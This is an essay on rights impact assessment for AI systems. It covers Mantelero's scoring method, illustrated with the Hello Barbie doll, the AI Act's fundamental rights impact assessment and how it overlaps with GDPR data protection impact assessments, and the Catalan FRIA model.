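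Because exposure is a share, the method can underrate harms to small groups. The car insurer, for example, charges more for driving at night. If shift workers are a small fraction of its customers, their exposure is 1, and even a harm that is highly likely to reach them gets a likelihood of only 4 out of 15. If the assessor treats shift workers as a separate population, the same harm gets 15. The scale includes no instruction to do this, so somebody must notice the group first.

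Once every right has a rating, the assessor plots the ratings on a radial graph, with one axis for each right, to see which problem to tackle first. The team then changes the design and rates the remaining risks, repeating both steps as often as necessary. It can also record factors that legally exclude a risk, such as a law that requires the feature or a competing interest that prevails.

A gain for one right cannot cancel harm to another. Mantelero takes this rule from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which contrasts human rights with carbon emissions. A company can offset a tonne of carbon dioxide by preventing a tonne elsewhere, but rights are indivisible and interrelated, so a toy that helps children learn does not make up for spying on them. This is also why Mantelero prefers the graph to a single total. An average treats all the rights as equally important, and he calls it a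 "somewhat imprecise synthesis", though his own example ends with one.

### A talking doll

That example is Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel sold in English-speaking markets and later withdrew. When a child held down the belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording over the internet, and software chose a reply from more than 8,000 scripted lines. Parents could listen to the recordings and delete them. Mantelero imagines how the makers might have assessed the doll during its design and considers three areas of rights.

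He finds that the doll poses the greatest risk to privacy and data protection. It records long, largely unsupervised conversations, so he rates the probability of harm high, and he rates exposure very high because every user faces the risk. He rates gravity high because young children may reveal sensitive things, and the effort needed to overcome the harm medium because parents can supervise the doll and erase recordings. To reduce the risk, he proposes avoiding questions that invite personal disclosures, leaving the AI off until a parent activates it, limiting storage, and not using conversations for marketing. With these measures, he rates probability and exposure low and gravity medium.

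Under freedom of thought, he considers the values that the doll passes on. One line reads "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Parents can look through a picture book before buying it, but hardly any will read the doll's 8,000 lines of dialogue. He rates probability and exposure medium, and gravity and effort low, because few of the lines convey values and those that do are not very controversial. A more diverse writing team, content that parents can adjust and a visual map of the topics would reduce the probability to low. He adds that the assessment would change completely if the AI composed its replies from web searches.

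The main danger to psychological and physical safety is a hacker who speaks to the child through the doll. Mantelero rates the probability medium, because the doll is easy to hack but offers attackers little profit, and exposure low, because children mostly use it at home or at school. He rates gravity and effort medium. Stronger authentication, encryption and no links to other devices reduce the probability to low.

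| Right | Likelihood before | Severity before | Impact before | Likelihood after | Severity after | Impact after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Very high | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Mantelero explains that the improvement is modest because the real doll already had several of these safeguards. He rates the remaining likelihood for privacy as low in the text but medium in the table, though the final impact is medium either way.

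A competent DPIA would have covered most of this, including the recordings, their storage, the parents' role and the companies that receive the data. It would have listed hacking as a security risk, and a careful assessor would have considered how hacking could endanger the child, since Recital 75 mentions physical damage. It would probably have left out the doll's script. On a narrow reading of Article 35, a line about motherhood raises no data protection problem, however many children hear it. The broad reading would include the line in the DPIA, because the doll processes a child's speech to choose it and freedom of thought is among the rights at stake. A doll that spoke the same lines at random, without recording anyone, would not need a DPIA.

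The example therefore shows a real but fairly small gain over a good DPIA. It is also a test on paper, in which Mantelero chose the ratings himself after the doll's problems had become public. He inferred what parents and authorities would have told the makers from their comments on the real product.

### False precision

Scores like these can make a judgement about rights look like a measurement. Nobody has counted how often a talking doll changes what a child believes. The assessor chooses a word, converts it to a number and looks that number up in a grid whose intervals someone else set. For example, a harm that is highly likely to reach some people gets a likelihood score of 9, while one that may reach almost everyone gets 7, and the book does not explain why.

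Mantelero concedes that most of these things cannot be measured and that experts can only place a risk within a range. He wants them to base their judgement on case law, scholarship and the legal framework. He also argues that some grading is unavoidable, because if a law attaches duties to "high risk", somebody has to decide whether a product reaches that level. Grades also let a design team compare two versions of a product.

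This is a good defence of the four bands but a weaker one of the numbers behind them. Mantelero calls the scale in his grids cardinal, which implies that the differences between scores measure something. In the doll example, better security lowers the likelihood score for safety from 2 to 1 while the rating stays low, but it is hard to say what has halved. The scores are more useful as a record of the assessor's reasoning, because a critic who thinks the motherhood line is more harmful than Mantelero does can point to the exact rating they would change.

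### Why ethical and social questions go to a committee

Mantelero does not score ethical and social questions. In 2018 he planned to use a questionnaire to identify the issues and a committee, optional in easy cases, to apply the relevant rights and values. In *Beyond Data* he separates the human rights part from the ethical and social part more clearly, using questionnaires and risk scales for the first and experts for the second.

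His reason is that charters and court decisions set out rights, so an assessor can work from a common list. Social values vary between communities and are rarely written down. A standard form might include a question about whether a product respects local values, but the person filling it in may not know what those values are. Experts can talk to the people concerned and find problems that the form's author did not foresee. Mantelero wants the committee to have legal, ethical and sociological expertise, and knowledge of the field in which the system will operate.

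Many companies already had ethics boards, but he finds that these lacked a broader framework of rights. The committee he proposes would apply human rights to each case instead of inventing its own general principles. It could be inside or outside the company, provided its members had no conflicts of interest, and smaller firms could share one to save money. He also wants it to document its decisions.

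Mantelero anticipates the complaint that this is paternalistic, because a company might drop a use of data that some customers would accept. He admits to a "slightly paternalistic approach" and defends it by pointing to the weakness of consent. He adds that publishing the assessment would help customers choose for themselves. In the voluntary version, the company can also still decide whether and how to act on the findings.

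## How the GDPR and AI Act assessments fit together

HRESIA is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. This duty, set out in Article 27, will apply from 2 December 2027. Most of these organisations also have to do a DPIA, which has led to a dispute over whether the EU is making them do the same work twice.

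### Who must carry out a FRIA

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, who use them under their own authority. Article 27 applies only to deployers. It covers public bodies, and private entities that provide public services, when they use a system from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes education, employment, welfare benefits, policing, migration and justice. Article 27 exempts one listed area, critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. It also covers any deployer, public or private, that uses an AI system to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance.

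A bank that scores loan applicants will need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A car insurer that charges more for night driving will not need one, even if the charge falls heavily on shift workers, because Annex III of the AI Act mentions only life and health insurance.

Article 27, which the compliance site RGPD reproduces in its current form under the title *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires the deployer to set out:

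- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The third item addresses part of Mantelero's complaint about the DPIA, because it mentions groups and does not require the deployer to hold data about them. The last item is weaker than its GDPR counterpart because it covers what the deployer will do once a risk has materialised, while Article 35 requires measures to address the risk in advance. Article 27 also contains no test of necessity, and only a recital suggests consulting the people affected.

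### What the FRIA takes from the DPIA

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the origins of the new duty to conduct an FRIA and proposes the main elements of a template. The FRIA and the DPIA follow the same basic procedure. The organisation that will use the technology assesses it beforehand, in the setting where it will operate, and updates the assessment when something changes. Both assessments consider harm to people, not losses to the organisation.

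To decide whether it must do an assessment, a controller under the GDPR has to judge for itself whether its processing is likely to pose a high risk, while a deployer under the AI Act mostly checks whether Annex III lists its system. The list reduces argument about what "high risk" means, but the deployer of an unlisted system doesn't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), even if the system does serious harm.

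A DPIA normally stays in the controller's files unless a high risk remains, whereas a deployer must normally send its FRIA results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems against the Act. The deployer may be exempt if the authority has allowed the system into use before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 sets no deadline for a reply and does not specify what should happen if a grave risk remains. Breaches of Article 27 are also not on the Act's list of offences that carry EU-wide maximum fines, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA will depend largely on national law.

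Deployers will submit their results on a questionnaire that the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has to write. Mantelero sees limits to such a questionnaire. It can prompt a university to list the students its software might affect, but someone still has to judge how badly a wrong mark would hurt them.

### A university that marks essays with AI

Suppose a public university wants to use AI software to mark first-year essays and will award scholarships partly on those marks. Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so the university, as deployer, needs a FRIA. As controller, it also needs a DPIA because the automated evaluation will significantly affect the students.

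| Question | Where it belongs | What the university can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| What will the software do, and in which courses? | Both | One description, to which the FRIA adds the period and frequency of use |
| What data does it need, on what legal basis, and for how long? | DPIA | The FRIA can refer to the answer as background |
| Could the university reach its aim with less data? | DPIA | Nothing, since the FRIA has no necessity test |
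| Whom could the software affect? | Both | The DPIA's list of students, to which the FRIA adds anyone else affected |
| Could it mark some groups down unfairly? | Both | One analysis, if it compares groups |
| Could essays or marks leak? | Mainly DPIA | The FRIA can refer to the security analysis |
| Could it change what students dare to write? | Mainly FRIA | A broad DPIA may already cover this |
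| Who can overrule the software? | Both | One answer |
| How can a student challenge a mark? | Mainly FRIA | The DPIA's account of students' data protection rights |
| What do students think of the plan? | DPIA, "where appropriate" | The FRIA can use their replies |

The university avoids the most duplicate work on the question of unfair marks. If the software marks down students with dyslexia, both assessments should reveal it, and the university needs to compare these students' marks with other students' marks only once. This requires knowing which students have dyslexia, which is health data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data,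 including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The comparison therefore creates new processing that the DPIA has to cover.

Other effects are easier to miss in a DPIA. Students whose essays are marked by a lecturer may lose scholarships to students whom the software marks too generously, even though the software never processes the first group's essays. Students may also learn to write the cautious prose that the software rewards. A DPIA should consider this effect on free expression under the broad reading of Article 35 that Pasqualone defends, but it need not under the narrow reading.

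Official guidance could push such questions further towards the FRIA. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a draft form for DPIAs, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). Its risk section has a heading for impacts "caused by non-default, accidental, unlawful, or abnormal events". Software that works as intended but marks dyslexic students down fits this description only if somebody has already recognised the result as unlawful discrimination. Otherwise, the university would have to raise the problem elsewhere in the form, for instance when it discusses proportionality.

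### Overlap or duplication

The complaint about double work is older than the AI Act. While the EU was still negotiating the Act, AWO (2023) argued in a legal opinion that a FRIA would add real protection and that any overlap with the DPIA was easy to resolve. It also argued that providers cannot fully assess how a system will affect rights once someone else uses it. For example, the maker of the marking software doesn't know how a particular university awards its scholarships.

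By 2025 political opinion had shifted towards simplification. The European Law Institute's *Simpler, Fairer, More Effective* (2025) quotes the warning in the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness that overlaps and possible inconsistencies between the GDPR and the AI Act could exclude European companies from early AI innovation. The institute wanted lighter duties for small firms but insisted that the overall protection of fundamental rights should not fall.

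*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament's industry committee (ITRE), found that the EU's digital laws are each well targeted on their own but together create "significant regulatory complexity". Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA* reported that the study's examples included redundant impact assessments. According to MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, the study also recommended targeted legislative changes to streamline overlapping duties on fundamental rights.

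In *About DPIA and FRIA*, an October post on his university website, Mantelero (2025) quotes and disputes the study's specific points about the two assessments. According to the study, the GDPR and the AI Act place duties on different parties, view risk differently and rely on different supervisory authorities. It acknowledged that this was "not strictly a legal inconsistency" but concluded that poor alignment creates burdens in practice.

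The university example shows why an organisation might agree. Without a joint form, the same staff would describe the same software twice. They might also have to deal with one authority about a high residual risk to data protection and another about the FRIA.

Mantelero replies that the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) overlap but do not duplicate each other. They overlap only if the AI system processes personal data and the deployer is also the controller. For such cases, Article 27(4) of the AI Act provided at the time that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. An organisation that repeated the whole DPIA in its FRIA would therefore be applying the law badly.

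He is right about the law, but those conditions are more common than his argument implies. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* notes that high-risk systems affecting individuals typically process personal data, so the two assessments largely overlap in practice. The deployer will often also be the controller, because it decides what the system is used for. The legal answer to the charge of duplication is good, but most deployers would still need a practical way to combine the two assessments.

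Mantelero points out that several countries have made their data protection authority a market surveillance authority too, which helps organisations only in those countries. He also argues that the AI Act, like the GDPR, considers risk in context, contrary to the study's suggestion. Annex III classifies a system as high-risk in the abstract, and the FRIA then examines it in a particular setting, where safeguards may make the risk acceptable. The GDPR similarly combines the two steps, since Article 35(3) lists cases that always need a DPIA.

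Germany had gone further than the study and suggested dropping the FRIA. Mantelero answers that people's rights would remain without it, because they do not depend on Article 27. If the university's software discriminates, the students can still sue, and the university may have to pay compensation and replace the software. He therefore presents the FRIA as a way to find such problems while they are still cheap to fix, and warns that abolishing it would reduce public trust in AI.

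This reply works well against critics who think that removing the FRIA would free deployers from respecting rights. It is less effective against a critic who accepts those rights but doubts that another document will protect them. Whether that critic is right depends on how many problems FRIAs catch that a good DPIA would miss, and on how much FRIAs cost. Mantelero gives no figures for either in his post.

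He also questions the study's independence because some of its authors belong to a law firm that advises IT companies. Mantelero has an interest in the dispute as well, since he designed a leading FRIA model and was developing a joint version when he wrote the post. He largely agrees with the study on the remedy, as both recommend joint templates for the two assessments.

### The law after July 2026

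The EU's July amendments kept the FRIA but changed how it relates to the DPIA. They also moved deployers' deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments are separate from the Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR, which is still under negotiation.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the EU market before the new date unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that keeps using an unchanged older credit-scoring system may never need to do a FRIA for it. The DPIA requirement has not been postponed, so for now the DPIA is the only one of the two assessments that EU law requires anyone to carry out.

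Article 27(4) no longer contains the words "shall complement", on which Mantelero relied. Under the new text, a deployer whose DPIA already meets some of the FRIA's requirements may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The AI Office's questionnaire must allow both options.

The change supports Mantelero's conclusion but removes the wording he based it on. The law now expressly allows a deployer to reuse its earlier work, but it treats the FRIA as a separate document. Copying material from the DPIA will often be safer than only referring to it, because the market surveillance authority receives the completed questionnaire but may not have the DPIA.

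The official forms are still unfinished. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's page written after the amendments, describes the AI Office's questionnaire as still in development. The EDPB's consultation on its DPIA template ran until 9 June 2026, and Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reported that the board was reviewing the replies before adopting a final version. The Netherlands has its own instrument, the IAMA, for assessing how algorithms affect human rights. According to ICTRecht's *AI in the public sector*, a February 2026 update aligned the IAMA with the AI Act, and the Dutch interior ministry has published guidance on using it alongside the government's DPIA form.

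### The Catalan model and the joint assessment

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) published the first version of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) model on 28 January 2025. Mantelero led the working group of data protection officers that developed it. The model's phases closely follow those of his human rights impact assessment (HRIA), from planning and scoping to managing the risks.

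APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) describes four trials on real projects in education, worker management, healthcare and welfare services. Digital Policy Alert's *Catalan Data Protection Authority launches pioneering model for developing artificial intelligence solutions* identifies one of them as a learning analytics platform, which is close to the university example. The entry form also lists the organisations that had adopted the model by mid-2025, including the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities.

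The trials show that organisations can use the method on real systems, and its adoption elsewhere suggests that other authorities find it useful. But the authority wrote the entry form to make its own case for an award. In it, the authority does not compare the FRIA with a good DPIA of the same project or say how many hours the work took. It says the assessment needs a team with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management, and a small public body may struggle to assemble one.

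The joint version is at an earlier stage. In October 2025, Mantelero wrote that he and APDCAT were developing a combined DPIA-FRIA model and that the first test results were "positive". He did not say what they tested or how they measured success. In an undated notice about its updated DPIA software, APDCAT says that its network of data protection officers is working to integrate the two assessments to reduce the burden on organisations.

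One difficulty they will face is that the software's safeguards are designed for information security. The software asks the user to identify threats to individuals and rate each as low, medium, high or very high, much as the HRIA does. But its catalogue of safeguards comes from Spain's National Security Framework, a standard for protecting public information systems. Those measures would help the university keep its students' essays confidential. To stop the essay-grading software from marking dyslexic students down, the joint model would need other safeguards, such as a second marker or a different way of awarding scholarships.
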